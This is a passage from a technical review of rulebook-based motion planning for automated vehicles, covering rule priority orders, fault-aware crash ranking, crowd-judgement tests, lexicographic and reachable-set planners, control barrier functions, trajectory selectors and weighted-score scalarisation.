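Adding a rule anywhere else can overturn earlier decisions. Suppose the obstacle rulebook ranks clearance above lane keeping, so that c wins, and an engineer then adds a rule against crossing a solid line and ranks it above clearance. If the lane boundary is a solid line, c and d now break a higher rule than b does, and b wins. Even a rule that ranks above no other rule can change a decision. In a rulebook with only blockage, lane keeping and path length, b beats c. If an engineer adds clearance without ranking it against lane keeping, b no longer beats c. If the engineer later merges clearance and lane keeping, either b or c can win, depending on the weights.

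These limits affect how lawmakers and companies could divide the task of setting priorities. In Iowa State University's account, Slutsky suggests that the law could set base priorities and manufacturers could add others consistent with them. For example, a law might put avoiding harm to people and property first, and let each company decide whether staying in lane matters more than staying away from the kerb. Companies could add their priorities using only the three safe edits. Lawmakers who later add a rule near the top would not have the assurance those edits provide, and manufacturers would have to retest any behaviour the new rule affects.

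Regional rules are harder to fit in. Censi and colleagues give driving on a particular side of the road as an example of a local rule, but a region could hardly add it at the bottom, below comfort. The international rulebook would need a general rule near the top, such as "drive on the legally correct side", and each region would define how to score it.

### Ranking crashes by fault

Censi and colleagues also use a rulebook to distinguish crashes the car causes from crashes others cause. In their example, a car cannot stop before an obstacle in its lane, and if it crosses the double solid line, it will hit an oncoming vehicle and be at fault. Their rulebook ranks the rule against at-fault collisions above the rule against collisions caused by others, so the car stays in its lane.

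One experiment tested this ranking with the nuTonomy planner. The planner received false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m away, each approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 m to stop. The violation score was the car's expected speed at impact under full braking. With a single rule for all collisions, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions had higher priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

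The fault-aware ranking therefore favored the faster crash. A "safety-first" rulebook with this strict order puts avoiding blame ahead of reducing harm, however severe the crash. For example, touching another car at 1 m/s counts as worse than a crash at 15 m/s if the self-driving car is to blame only for the first.

One moral argument for this order is that the driver in the opposite lane was obeying the law, and swerving would have made that driver suffer for someone else's mistake. If cars routinely moved danger onto whoever was easiest to hit, driving carefully would protect people less. But manufacturers also have a financial reason to prefer crashes for which they are not liable. A regulator could rank harm to people first and use fault only to choose between equally harmful crashes. In the experiment, that order would make the car swerve again if harm rises with the car's speed at impact.

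### Testing a ranking against human judgement

A ranking that seems sensible to its designers may look unreasonable to other people. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested one ranking against the judgement of ordinary drivers. The team, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Motional, built 92 simulated traffic scenes and several ways of driving through each. They showed pairs of videos to 65 people who had each driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and asked which drive was more reasonable, collecting 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs.

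Separately, experts wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. Avoiding collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, came first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying in the drivable area. The rulebook could not rank 118 pairs of drives, mostly because one drive passed too close to a vehicle on the right and the other too close to one on the left. For those pairs, the researchers used a small decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions. They compared this combination with models trained on some scenes and tested on others. One of these, logistic regression, is in effect a weighted sum with weights learned from the judgements.

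| Method | Agreement with the crowd, all pairs | Agreement on the clearest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression (weighted sum) | 79.1% | 90.4% |
| Expert rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 86.4% |

The median participant agreed with the crowd's overall verdict 84.1% of the time. Across all pairs, the difference between the strict ranking and the weighted sum is well within the variation between test runs, so the experts lost little accuracy, and gained none, by choosing an order that anyone can read.

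Chang and colleagues later tested their own rulebook on the same data and reached 80.9%. They used 15 of their 19 rules, leaving out progress and comfort because of limits in the data. They attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people, since individual participants often disagreed with the majority. Such differences cannot fully explain the older rulebook's errors, because it got about 13% of pairs wrong even when more than nine in ten participants agreed.

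A strict order of rules can favor the drive that people like less. In one pair of drives, the car either passed much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The strict order ranked the second drive as worse because the rule about staying on the correct side had higher priority, but all 14 participants who saw the pair preferred that drive. Helou and colleagues suggest adding a tolerance that ignores breaches of a higher-ranked rule below a threshold learned from data.

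The learned models made a more worrying mistake when the choice was between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a vehicle. Logistic regression and the random forest both chose to hit the pedestrian, while the rulebook and 29 of 34 participants chose to hit the vehicle. About 14% of the pairs already included a collision, and the researchers note that they could have given such pairs more weight in training. Even so, average agreement is a poor test of a safety ranking, because a model can score well overall and still get the most serious cases wrong.

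The videos also had no traffic lights or bicycles, the other road users didn't react to the car, and it wasn't always clear whether a collision had happened. More fundamentally, the participants judged what looked reasonable, so their answers can show that people would find a ranking acceptable, but not that it prevents crashes.

### Who chooses the order, and for which scenes?

Somebody has to choose the ranking, which is hard when there are many rules. With 14 rules there are 91 pairs to consider, and Chang and colleagues count more than $10^{35}$ possible orders for their 19 rules. They make the task manageable by sorting the rules into seven groups and ranking the groups. Rules that directly affect people's safety come first, and passenger comfort comes near the bottom. According to the *Rulebooks* documentation for their project, ScenicRules, engineers write each rule as a short program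 that calculates a violation score, and they list the priorities in a text file. Moving a group therefore takes a small edit that other people can read.

Censi and colleagues think regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability. These regulations would be national or global and follow an informed public debate, and manufacturers could settle the remaining priorities. Censi and colleagues treat human safety as fixed at the top and every other priority between groups of rules as open to discussion. But their fault example suggests that the top is open too, since ranking human safety highest doesn't settle whether blame or severity takes priority, a question the public debate would have to address first.

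*An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to record why each driving rule is there. It uses an ontology, which is a machine-readable description of concepts and how they relate. The ontology links each manoeuvre a car may perform in a given situation to its source, such as the German traffic code, and to the developers' assumptions. At a pedestrian crossing, passengers may expect the car to stop only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians expect it to slow down early. Developers may also assume that an adult who is away from the marked crossing will wait, but a child might not. The ontology makes such choices visible and lets software check them for contradictions. It covers which manoeuvres are appropriate, so developers would still need a rulebook to choose the least bad trajectory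 when none of those manoeuvres is possible.

A harder objection to answer is that no single ranking suits every scene. Chang and colleagues give several examples. An ambulance on duty may need to rank progress above the rules about lanes and direction. At a busy junction, where hesitation confuses other drivers, being predictable may matter more than usual. A car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance.

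To measure how much context matters, they kept the safety-critical group at the top and searched for the order of the other four groups that best matched the crowd's judgements in each of the 92 scenes. Agreement with the crowd rose from about 81% to 86%. This probably overstates the benefit, because the search chose among 24 possible orders using only about 18 judged pairs per scene on average. Some of the improvement is likely to be luck that would not carry over to new scenes.

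Another possible remedy is to change the clearance rule itself. In one scene, several pedestrians walked up close to the car, and the default order favoured an evasive manoeuvre to restore the clearance. Participants mostly wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the breach, so the search ranked predictability above clearance for that scene. Chang and colleagues point out that a clearance rule that distinguished between breaches by the car and breaches by others could avoid this problem, and the order could then stay the same in every scene.

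Building context into the rules hides some of the decisions in scoring formulas. When Chang and colleagues changed the rule about the correct side of the road to check only the centre of the car instead of the whole vehicle, the preferred drive changed in 69 pairs, even though every priority stayed the same.

Switching between orders keeps the priorities explicit, but the car has to recognise which kind of scene it is in. If it mistakes a quiet street for a busy junction, it will apply the wrong order. Keeping the collision rules at the top of every order limits the effect of such a mistake. The mistake can still change how the car ranks lane keeping, distance and comfort, but avoiding a collision will come before all of them.

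## How does a planner work through the ranking one level at a time?

A ranking determines which of two trajectories is better, but a planner cannot compare every pair because a moving car has infinitely many possible trajectories. The most common solution is to turn the ranking into a series of ordinary optimisation problems, one for each rule, starting with the highest-ranked rule. Researchers call this "preemptive" optimisation.

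### One optimisation problem per rule

The planner starts with the set $X$ of all trajectories that the car can physically drive. It finds the lowest violation score that any of them achieves on the top rule, written $v_1^*$. It then minimises the second score, but only among trajectories that score no worse than $v_1^*$ on the first rule, and continues in the same way down the list. The problem at level $i$ is

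$$v_i^* = \min_{x \in X} v_i(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_j(x) \le v_j^* \text{ for all } j < i.$$

The trajectory that solves the last problem is the best in the lexicographic order. If another trajectory beat it, the two would tie on every rule above some rule $k$, and the other would score lower on $k$. But then the planner would have found that lower score at level $k$.

For a small invented case, suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist. The planner chooses how far the car crosses the centre line, from 0 to 1 m, and how fast it drives, from 2 to 10 m/s. If the car stays in its lane, it passes 0.9 m from the cyclist, and every metre across the line adds a metre of clearance. The rules, in order of priority, are:

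1. **Clearance.** The car should leave 1.5 m at speeds up to 5 m/s, and another 0.1 m for each m/s above that. The score is the number of metres missing.
2. **Lane keeping.** The score is the distance over the line, in metres.
3. **Punctuality.** The score is the time lost over the next 50 m, compared with driving at 10 m/s.

| Level | Planner minimises | Limits from the levels above | Best score |
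|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing clearance | None | 0 m |
| 2 | Distance over the line | Missing clearance: 0 m | 0.6 m |
| 3 | Delay | Missing clearance: 0 m; distance over the line: 0.6 m | 5 s |

Many trajectories give full clearance, including one that crosses the line by a metre at 9 m/s. At level 2, lane keeping, the planner keeps only those that cross by exactly 0.6 m, which gives enough clearance only at speeds up to 5 m/s. At level 3, punctuality, it picks the fastest of these. If punctuality ranked above lane keeping, the planner would choose the 9 m/s trajectory, with a delay of about 0.6 s.

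Suppose parked cars on the other side let the car cross by only 0.4 m. The best score at level 1 is then a clearance shortfall of 0.2 m, which the planner uses as the new limit for the levels below. It still chooses 5 m/s, because any higher speed would increase the shortfall.

The method has two practical weaknesses. Computation grows with the number of rules, as Halder and colleagues point out, because each rule adds another problem to solve. The planner must also find the true minimum at every level. If it stops at a shortfall of 0.1 m when zero was possible, 0.1 m becomes the limit for the lower levels, which can then give up that much clearance to save time.

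Control engineers applied lexicographic optimisation to cars before rulebooks became common. Rasekhipour and colleagues used it in 2018 to prioritise obstacles, and Wang and colleagues built it into a model predictive controller for ethical decisions in 2020.

### Planning speed within reachable sets

*Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints* (Halder, Christ and Althoff, 2023) uses the level-by-level method to plan a car's speed along a fixed path. This is narrower than full driving, but it is enough for some vehicles. Halder and Althoff (2022) designed an earlier speed planner with an autonomous shuttle from the car-parts maker ZF in mind, which follows a predefined path with the help of magnetic positioning.

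The 2023 planner ranks collision avoidance first, followed by traffic rules, the mission and comfort. It treats collision avoidance as a hard constraint, using reachable sets. A reachable set contains every combination of position and speed that the car could have at a given moment without having hit anything. The planner computes these sets one time step after another:

$$R_{k+1} = \{\, x' \notin F_{k+1} : x' = f(x,u) \text{ for some } x \in R_k \text{ and some allowed control } u \,\}.$$

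Here $f$ is the model of the car's motion and $F_{k+1}$ contains the states in which the car would overlap an obstacle at the next step. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s that can speed up or slow down at up to 5 m/s² will travel between 7.5 and 12.5 m in one second. If a lorry will occupy everything beyond 11 m, the planner removes those positions and calculates the next set from what remains. The exact sets take too long to compute, so the planner uses slightly larger ones made of simple convex shapes.

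If the last set is empty, the car has no collision-free trajectory over the planning horizon. The planner then returns no trajectory, and a separate system must carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre. Unlike a pure minimum-violation planner, this design therefore never ranks one collision against another.

Below the hard constraint come five rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. In order, they require the car to:

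- keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and restore it within a set time if someone cuts in
- avoid braking without a reason
- obey speed limits
- avoid holding up traffic
- reach the goal area on time.

Each statement has a robustness, a number that is positive when the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative when it does not. The violation score is the size of any negative robustness. At each level, the planner maximises robustness even beyond zero, but later levels only have to keep that robustness from falling below zero. For example, a car that could stay 10 m further back than the safe distance may give up those 10 m for a lower-priority rule, but it may not get closer than the safe distance.

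Halder and colleagues describe in detail one scene in which the car cannot satisfy every rule. It can obey the speed limit and avoid holding up traffic, so those two violation scores stay at zero. The other scores change as follows.

| After optimising | Safe distance | Unnecessary braking | Goal on time | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 0.04 | 0.94 | 10.20 | 54.18 |
| Unnecessary braking | 0.04 | 0.89 | 9.67 | 53.21 |
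| Speed limit | 0.04 | 0.89 | 9.46 | 75.82 |
| Traffic flow | 0.04 | 0.89 | 9.70 | 41.03 |
| Goal on time | 0.04 | 0.89 | 9.11 | 19.25 |
| Comfort | 0.04 | 0.89 | 9.11 | 6.03 |

Once the planner has optimised a rule, that rule's score never gets worse. The scores of lower-ranked rules can improve or worsen until the planner optimises them, as discomfort does when it rises from 53.21 to 75.82. The last step makes the ride much smoother without changing any other score in the table.

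Every row is also a complete trajectory the car could drive. If the computer runs out of time after the second level, the car still has a trajectory that does as well as possible on the two most important rules. Having many levels is therefore less of a problem, provided the solver finishes the first few in time.

The planner finds the true minimum at each level using mixed-integer optimisation, which combines continuous quantities such as speed with yes-or-no variables. The yes-or-no variables indicate which of the convex shapes the car is in at each step and which parts of a rule currently apply. The safe distance depends on the square of the speed, which the solver cannot handle directly, so the planner replaces the curve with a conservative approximation made of straight pieces. A typical problem has about 19,300 variables and 21,900 constraints. The planner found a trajectory in all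 1,780 CommonRoad scenarios tested, with an average solver time of 0.33 seconds.

### A hard minimum gap with ranked margins above it

A planner can also split a single safety aim into a hard part and a ranked part. Hasanzadeh, Kargarian and Farasat (2026), in *Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic*, do this for the distance to the vehicle ahead. If $g$ is the gap between the bumpers and $v$ is the car's speed, they require

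$$g \ge d_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad g + \varepsilon \ge d_0 + T_h v, \quad \varepsilon \ge 0.$$

The first condition is a hard minimum. The second gives the gap the car should keep, which grows with speed, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the actual gap falls short of it. Suppose the minimum is 4 m, $d_0$ is 6 m and $T_h$ is 1.5 s. At 12 m/s, the car should keep a gap of 24 m. A gap of 20 m is allowed but has a violation score of 4 m, while a gap of 3.9 m is not allowed.

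The planner ranks four scores above the hard minimum. It first minimises the missing margins, then forbidden lane changes, then harsh acceleration and jerk, and finally a weighted sum of energy use, lane changes, progress and a few other terms. The car will therefore make a forbidden lane change if that restores a proper margin, but it will not follow the vehicle ahead more closely to save fuel.

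The top score adds up the shortfall in metres over all time steps, so being 1 m short for ten seconds counts the same as being 10 m short for one second, even though the second case is usually more dangerous. The hard minimum limits the shortfall at any one time step, which is a good reason to combine it with the score.

Hasanzadeh and colleagues tested the planner in ten simulated city scenarios, each with 81 starting conditions, and it found a plan in all 810 cases. The ranking left enough freedom for a large saving in energy, the lowest level. Over the same distance, the planner used about a third less energy than a version that had the same traffic constraints but did not plan the use of the engine and motor.

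But the planner took about 15 seconds to produce each four-minute plan, and it received the movements of all surrounding traffic in advance. On a real road, another driver could cut in closer than the minimum gap, leaving the problem with no solution. The car would then need a fallback, as it does when Halder's reachable sets are empty.

### Staying in a safe set from moment to moment

The planners above optimise a whole stretch of driving at once. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) instead chooses the controls for one short interval at a time and builds the trajectory from the results. This requires a condition on the present controls that prevents trouble later, which a control barrier function provides.

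A barrier function $b(x)$ measures a safety margin, such as the distance to a pedestrian minus the required distance. The car is in the safe set when $b(x) \ge 0$. In the simplest case, the controls $u$ must satisfy

$$\dot b(x,u) + \gamma\, b(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 per second, a car with a 10 m margin may reduce it by up to 5 m each second. With a 1 m margin, it may reduce it by only half a metre each second, and with no margin left, it may not come any closer.

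If this condition always holds, then $b(t) \ge b(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so a margin that starts at zero or above never becomes negative. A car that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property called forward invariance.

A real car needs a longer version of the condition. In the model that Xiao and colleagues use, the controls are jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes, and steering acceleration. Neither changes the car's distance from a pedestrian immediately. Jerk changes acceleration, which changes speed, which changes distance. The planner therefore builds a chain of functions:

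$$\psi_0 = b, \qquad \psi_i = \dot\psi_{i-1} + \alpha_i(\psi_{i-1}) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero, like $\gamma b$ above, and $m$ is the number of times one must differentiate $b$ before the controls appear. The invariance theorem, from earlier work by Xiao and Belta, applies to controls that vary smoothly enough over time. If $\psi_0$ to $\psi_{m-1}$ are non-negative at the start and the controls keep $\psi_m$ non-negative, then all of them stay non-negative, including the margin $b$, because keeping each function in the chain non-negative imposes the simple condition on the one before it.

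A car 10 m from a pedestrian may fail the starting requirement even if it has enough distance now. If it is approaching too fast to keep enough distance, a later function in the chain is already negative. The theorem also assumes that suitable controls exist at every moment, but a car with limited brakes may have none.

A control Lyapunov function guides the car along its reference path, normally the middle of its lane. This function, $V(x)$, is zero when the car is on the path at the desired speed and grows as it deviates. The planner requires

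$$\dot V(x,u) + \epsilon V(x) \le \delta.$$

If the slack $\delta$ is zero, the deviation shrinks exponentially. A positive $\delta$ lets the car leave the path, for example to go around an obstacle, but increases the objective that the planner minimizes. The barrier conditions have no slack unless the planner relaxes a rule.

The car's state is known at each instant, so all these conditions are linear in the controls. The planner looks for the gentlest controls that satisfy them by solving a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Each program usually took less than 0.01 seconds to solve. The planner applies the controls for one interval, uses the vehicle model to calculate the next state and solves again, until it reaches the end of the scene.

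The conditions also have to be smooth, but the distance between two rectangles is not, because the closest points can lie on any combination of corners and edges. Xiao and colleagues therefore cover each vehicle with a row of overlapping discs and keep one vehicle's discs apart from the other's. The discs extend beyond the rectangle, so the car keeps slightly more distance than the rule requires.

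### Relaxing rules from the bottom up

If any of the quadratic programs has no solution, the car cannot keep all the rules. Xiao and colleagues group rules of equal priority into classes, and their planner searches for the least important classes that it can relax. With comfort as class 1, lane keeping and the speed limit as class 2, and collision avoidance as class 3, it tries these sets in order:

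nothing → {1} → {2} → {1, 2} → {3} → {1, 3} → {2, 3} → {1, 2, 3}.

The planner stops at the first set of relaxed classes that allows a solution at every instant of the scene. It keeps collision avoidance strict until it has tried relaxing every combination of the other classes. In the worst case, $N$ classes require $2^N$ attempts, or 1,024 for ten classes, whereas the level-by-level method would need ten.

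This search decides which classes the car may violate, but weights determine by how much. The planner gives each relaxed rule some slack and adds a penalty for that slack to the function it minimizes, with larger weights for more important rules. It still enforces the other classes strictly, but if it relaxes classes 1 and 2, a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh the penalty for a small breach of the lane rule. The penalty also applies to slack in the barrier condition, which differs from the violation score of the finished trajectory.

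The planner was tested in three simulated scenes with parked and moving vehicles and pedestrians. Its eight rules were ranked with pedestrian clearance at the top and a minimum speed at the bottom. In each scene, the car could not follow every rule, but relaxing the minimum speed was enough. In the first two, the car slowed down and passed, with scores of 0.539 and 0.646 for driving too slowly, on a scale from 0 to 1.

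In the third scene, the car stopped behind a parked vehicle. This was correct under the ranking because it broke only the lowest rule, but Xiao and colleagues thought it might not be desirable. They in effect overruled their ranking by also relaxing lane keeping and comfort, and the car then went around the vehicle. It scored 0.058 for leaving the lane and 0.359 for driving too slowly. A progress rule ranked above lane keeping would have produced the same kind of manoeuvre without an exception.

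### A pass-or-fail test for finished trajectories

Testers can also use this method to judge a trajectory that a car has already driven. They calculate its violation scores, then search for a better trajectory by relaxing only classes ranked at or below the most important one that the original violated. The original fails if they find a better one. Xiao and colleagues drew one trajectory by hand for each of three scenes, and all three trajectories failed.

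| Scene | Hand-drawn trajectory | Better trajectory that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum speed 0.682 | Minimum speed 0.539 |
| 2 | Pedestrian clearance 0.01, moving-vehicle clearance 0.22, lane 0.23 | Lane 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
| 3 | Moving-vehicle clearance 0.01, lane 0.025 | Lane 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

When a trajectory fails, the search has found a better one that anyone can inspect. Passing is weaker evidence, because it means only that the search found nothing better.

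In the third scene, the hand-drawn trajectory failed because of a clearance score of 0.01, even though the trajectory that beat it was far slower and crossed the lane boundary slightly more. The test is this severe because a trajectory fails if an alternative does even slightly better on the same rule. Xiao and colleagues expect the test to fail too many trajectories in practice and suggest adding a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation.

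### Sampling when some rules are unranked

Level-by-level optimisation requires a strict order of rules, so if a rulebook leaves some rules unranked, engineers have to rank them first. The method can then miss good compromises, such as trajectory e in the earlier obstacle example, which no strict order selects.

A planner can avoid this by generating many trajectories, comparing them directly under the rulebook, and keeping each one that no other trajectory beats. In the obstacle example, it would keep e as well as b and c, the winners under the two strict orders. It would then need another way to choose among the three. Halder and colleagues also raise this problem in their 2026 review of planning methods.

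According to the same review, sampling also works with any way of scoring violations, however irregular, and often finds good trajectories quickly. But it is only "probabilistically complete", meaning that the chance of finding a solution, if one exists, approaches certainty as the number of samples grows. Reyes Castro and colleagues, whose early planner also used sampling, proved that its answer almost surely converges to the best trajectory as it continues to sample. They ran it in simulation and on an autonomous urban vehicle system. Neither property guarantees how good the trajectory will be after a tenth of a second.

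### Choosing from a short list

Many driving systems contain a neural network that proposes several trajectories, each with a confidence score. The simplest way to use a ranking is to choose one of these trajectories. *RECTOR* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes such a selector from the self-driving lorry company Torc Robotics, which tested it for research and not as part of a product. The network proposes six five-second trajectories, and the selector scores them against rules in four tiers: safety, legal, road and comfort.

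The selector converts each violation into a number between 0 and 1 and averages the results within each tier. It then works down the tiers:

1. It finds the lowest safety score among the six trajectories and keeps every trajectory within 0.001 of it.
2. It repeats this for the legal, road and comfort tiers, each time using only the trajectories that remain.
3. If several are left, it picks the one in which the network has the most confidence.

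The selector keeps each trajectory whose score is within the tolerance of the best remaining score. With a tolerance of 0.001 and safety scores of 0, 0.0008 and 0.0016, it keeps the first two trajectories and drops the third, although the third is within 0.001 of the second. Applying the tolerance between pairs would be inconsistent, because the first would tie with the second and the second with the third, but the first would not tie with the third.

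The order is strict between tiers but not within them. The safety tier has five equally weighted rules, including ones on collisions, following distance and crosswalks, so each adds at most 0.2 to the tier score. A trajectory that breaks several milder safety rules can therefore score worse than one that breaks fewer rules but includes a collision. To prevent this, engineers would have to give collisions their own tier.

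Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the selector on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They took 12,800 scenes in which two road users interact and replayed each from several road users' points of view, which gave 43,219 test cases. They compared the selector with a system that always picks the trajectory with the highest confidence.

| Cases in which the chosen trajectory broke a rule | Highest confidence | RECTOR |
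|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.94% | 19.79% |
| Legal | 0.82% | 0.76% |
| Road | 1.60% | 1.55% |
| Comfort | 14.80% | 12.39% |
| Any tier | 40.32% | 32.41% |

Almost all of the improvement was in safety and comfort, and the checks added only 1.4 milliseconds of computing per case. But an equally weighted sum of the same scores did just as well on safety, so the gain came from checking the rules rather than from ranking them. Only 171 cases contained a real conflict between tiers. On average, 5.77 of the six trajectories passed the safety tier, and most of the remaining selection was based on comfort.

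The selector also helped when the network gave high confidence to an unsafe trajectory. The researchers tested this by adding an unsafe trajectory to the list and giving it the highest confidence. The system that selected by confidence chose it every time, while RECTOR rejected it in about 96% of cases.

These percentages describe rule scores, not crashes. The other road users in the recordings could not react to the chosen trajectory, and the selector used fast approximations of the rules. Its collision check missed 80.7% of the cases that Waymo's full rule evaluator flagged, because it flagged a case only when the outlines of two vehicles overlapped. It raised no false alarms, but it could rank an unsafe trajectory as safe. Hajieghrary and colleagues recommend running the full evaluator on the chosen trajectory before relying on it. Four other rules, including the one on right of way, had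 no approximation, so the selector ignored them.

The quality of the short list limits any selector. When all six trajectories break a safety rule, RECTOR returns the least bad one and raises a flag so that another system can brake or request a new plan. Hajieghrary and colleagues give two conflicting figures for how often this happens. They state that 3.2% of cases have no trajectory with a perfect safety score, but they also attribute 99.5% of the remaining safety violations to the lack of a better option, which would be nearly 20% of all cases. The higher figure fits the results better, because a selector that puts safety first would almost always take a perfect option if one existed.

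In preliminary runs with longer lists of eight or twelve trajectories, the selector did not systematically break fewer rules. It can only choose from the trajectories the network generates, so if all six drive through a junction and none waits, adding six more of the same kind will not help.

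## Can one weighted score reproduce a strict ranking?

Working through a ranking one level at a time means solving a separate problem for every rule, usually several times a second. Ordinary solvers minimise a single number, so planning would be simpler and faster if engineers could combine the ranked scores into one number (scalarisation) that always agreed with the ranking. No such number exists when scores can take any value in a range, but one does when they move in steps. Practical methods therefore round the scores or use a number that agrees with the ranking only some of the time.

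### Why continuous scores defeat every formula

In the cyclist example, squeezing past left the car 0.2 m short on clearance and saved seven seconds, so any weight above 35 per metre made the car wait. For a shortfall of 2 cm, the weight would have to exceed 350, and for 2 mm, 3,500. Because the shortfall can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight makes the car wait in every case.

Replacing the weighted score with a more complex formula doesn't help, because no real-valued function can represent a lexicographic order on two or more continuous scores. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this in 1954, and Penlington and colleagues cite his result as the reason for their method.

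The proof assumes that such a function exists and gives better trajectories lower values. For each possible clearance shortfall, the function must then give a trajectory with one second of delay a higher value than one with no delay, which leaves a gap between the two values. Both trajectories with a larger shortfall are worse than either trajectory with a smaller one, so the gap for the larger shortfall lies entirely above the gap for the smaller. Gaps for different shortfalls therefore never overlap.

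Every gap contains at least one fraction, such as 3/7, and because the gaps don't overlap, each contains a different one. There are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, because a numbered list can include every fraction but not every real number. There are therefore too few fractions for all the gaps, so the function cannot exist.

Computers store only finitely many numbers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but a weighted score still needs enormous weights to reproduce the strict ranking. If the software records clearance to a millionth of a metre and delays can reach a minute, the weight on clearance has to be about 60 million per metre.

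### Scores that move in steps

Suppose the top-priority score changes in steps of at least $s$, and the lower-priority costs always total less than $M$. Then any weight above $M/s$ on the top-priority score reproduces its strict priority, because a trajectory that does better on that score gains more than $M$ there and loses less than $M$ on everything else.

If a planner rounds clearance to the nearest 0.1 m and caps the delay at just under 60 s, any weight above 600 per metre reproduces the strict ranking. The rounding and the cap both matter. Without the cap, a car stuck behind a parked lorry could build up ten minutes of delay, which at a weight of 600 would count as much as a whole metre of clearance.

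With more than two rules, the engineer sets the weights from the bottom up, making each step on a rule cost more than all the lower rules can cost together. Halder and colleagues automate this in their 2026 planner. They sort each violation score into numbered levels and write the level numbers side by side in binary, with the most important rule first. This is the same as the weighted sum

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(x)\, 2^{B_i},$$

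where $c_i$ is the level number on rule $i$ and $B_i$ is the number of bits reserved for all the rules below it. Programmers call multiplication by a power of two "bit-shifting".

In the scene with the broken-down vehicle, the collision rule has two levels and needs one bit, progress has seven levels and needs three bits, and lane keeping has four levels and needs two bits. The weights are therefore 32 for collision, 4 for progress and 1 for lane keeping.

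| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Binary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Passes and stays out of its lane, milder violation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Passes and stays out of its lane, worse violation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Keeps its lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Keeps its lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

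Progress and lane keeping can together add at most 27 points (6 × 4 + 3), so a collision, which adds 32, always outweighs them. The software can also recover the separate levels from the total, which an ordinary weighted sum doesn't allow.

The weights grow quickly. Halder and colleagues' main experiments use 12 rules, two with two levels each and ten with 32 levels each, so the score takes 52 bits. The top rule's weight is about 2.25 quadrillion. That still fits in a standard 64-bit integer, and software for larger integers is widely available.

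### Rounding can reverse the order

Rounding also fixes the oversensitivity described earlier, where scores of 3.005 and 100 beat 3.006 and 2. Once 3.005 and 3.006 round to the same level, the second rule determines the choice. But the planner then no longer follows the original ranking exactly.

Halder and colleagues show how rounding can reverse the order of two trajectories. In the overtaking scene, progress scores between 5 and 7 are rounded to the same level. The trajectory with the worse lane violation makes slightly more progress, so a strict comparison ranks it higher. After rounding, the two tie on progress, and the lane rule puts them in the opposite order, 6 against 7.

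Like any tolerance, the levels have arbitrary edges, so scores of 5.1 and 6.9 tie while 6.9 and 7.1 do not. The ties are still consistent, unlike those from a tolerance applied between pairs of scores.

A violation score of zero has its own level, so even the smallest violation ranks below full compliance. With clearance rounded this way, the car still would not pass the cyclist if the gap were a millimetre too small, however long it had to wait. An engineer who wants the car to ignore negligible violations has to build that tolerance into the violation score.

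To measure the effect of rounding, Halder and colleagues generated 10,000 random test problems with eight rules, all simple enough to solve exactly. The average excess violation fell as they added levels. In one example with few levels, rounding made the planner break the second rule more than necessary so that it could satisfy the third, which a strict ranking forbids.

### Speed on 1,750 scenarios

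The combined score jumps from one whole number to the next, so a gradient-based solver has no slope to follow. Halder and colleagues' planner uses random sampling instead. It starts with 1,000 random variations on a sequence of steering and acceleration commands and shifts the sequence towards the variations with the lowest scores. It does this 20 times, using fewer and smaller variations each time, and returns the best trajectory it has found.

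A level-by-level version of this planner, using the same sampler, found no feasible solution in 51.3% of 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios. In the others, the two planners found almost equally good trajectories, but the level-by-level version took 4.9 seconds on average, while the single-score planner took 0.38 seconds, which is still longer than the planner's time step. The ratio is about 13, close to the number of rules, as expected if each rule adds another problem of similar size.

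The 51.3% figure is due more to this sampler than to level-by-level planning. In principle, every level has a solution, because the trajectory that solved the level above still meets all the limits. The sampler enforced those limits by discarding every sample that broke one, and often no samples remained. Halder's 2023 planner also worked level by level but used a different solver, and it had no such failures, although its task was easier.

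### Scores that record only pass or fail

In the 1,750 scenarios, the collision rule had a single bit. A scrape at walking pace and a crash at 50 km/h therefore tie on collisions, and their ranking depends on rules about lanes, distances or the schedule. Halder and colleagues mention that other divisions are possible, and a few extra bits for the severity of the impact would remove the problem.

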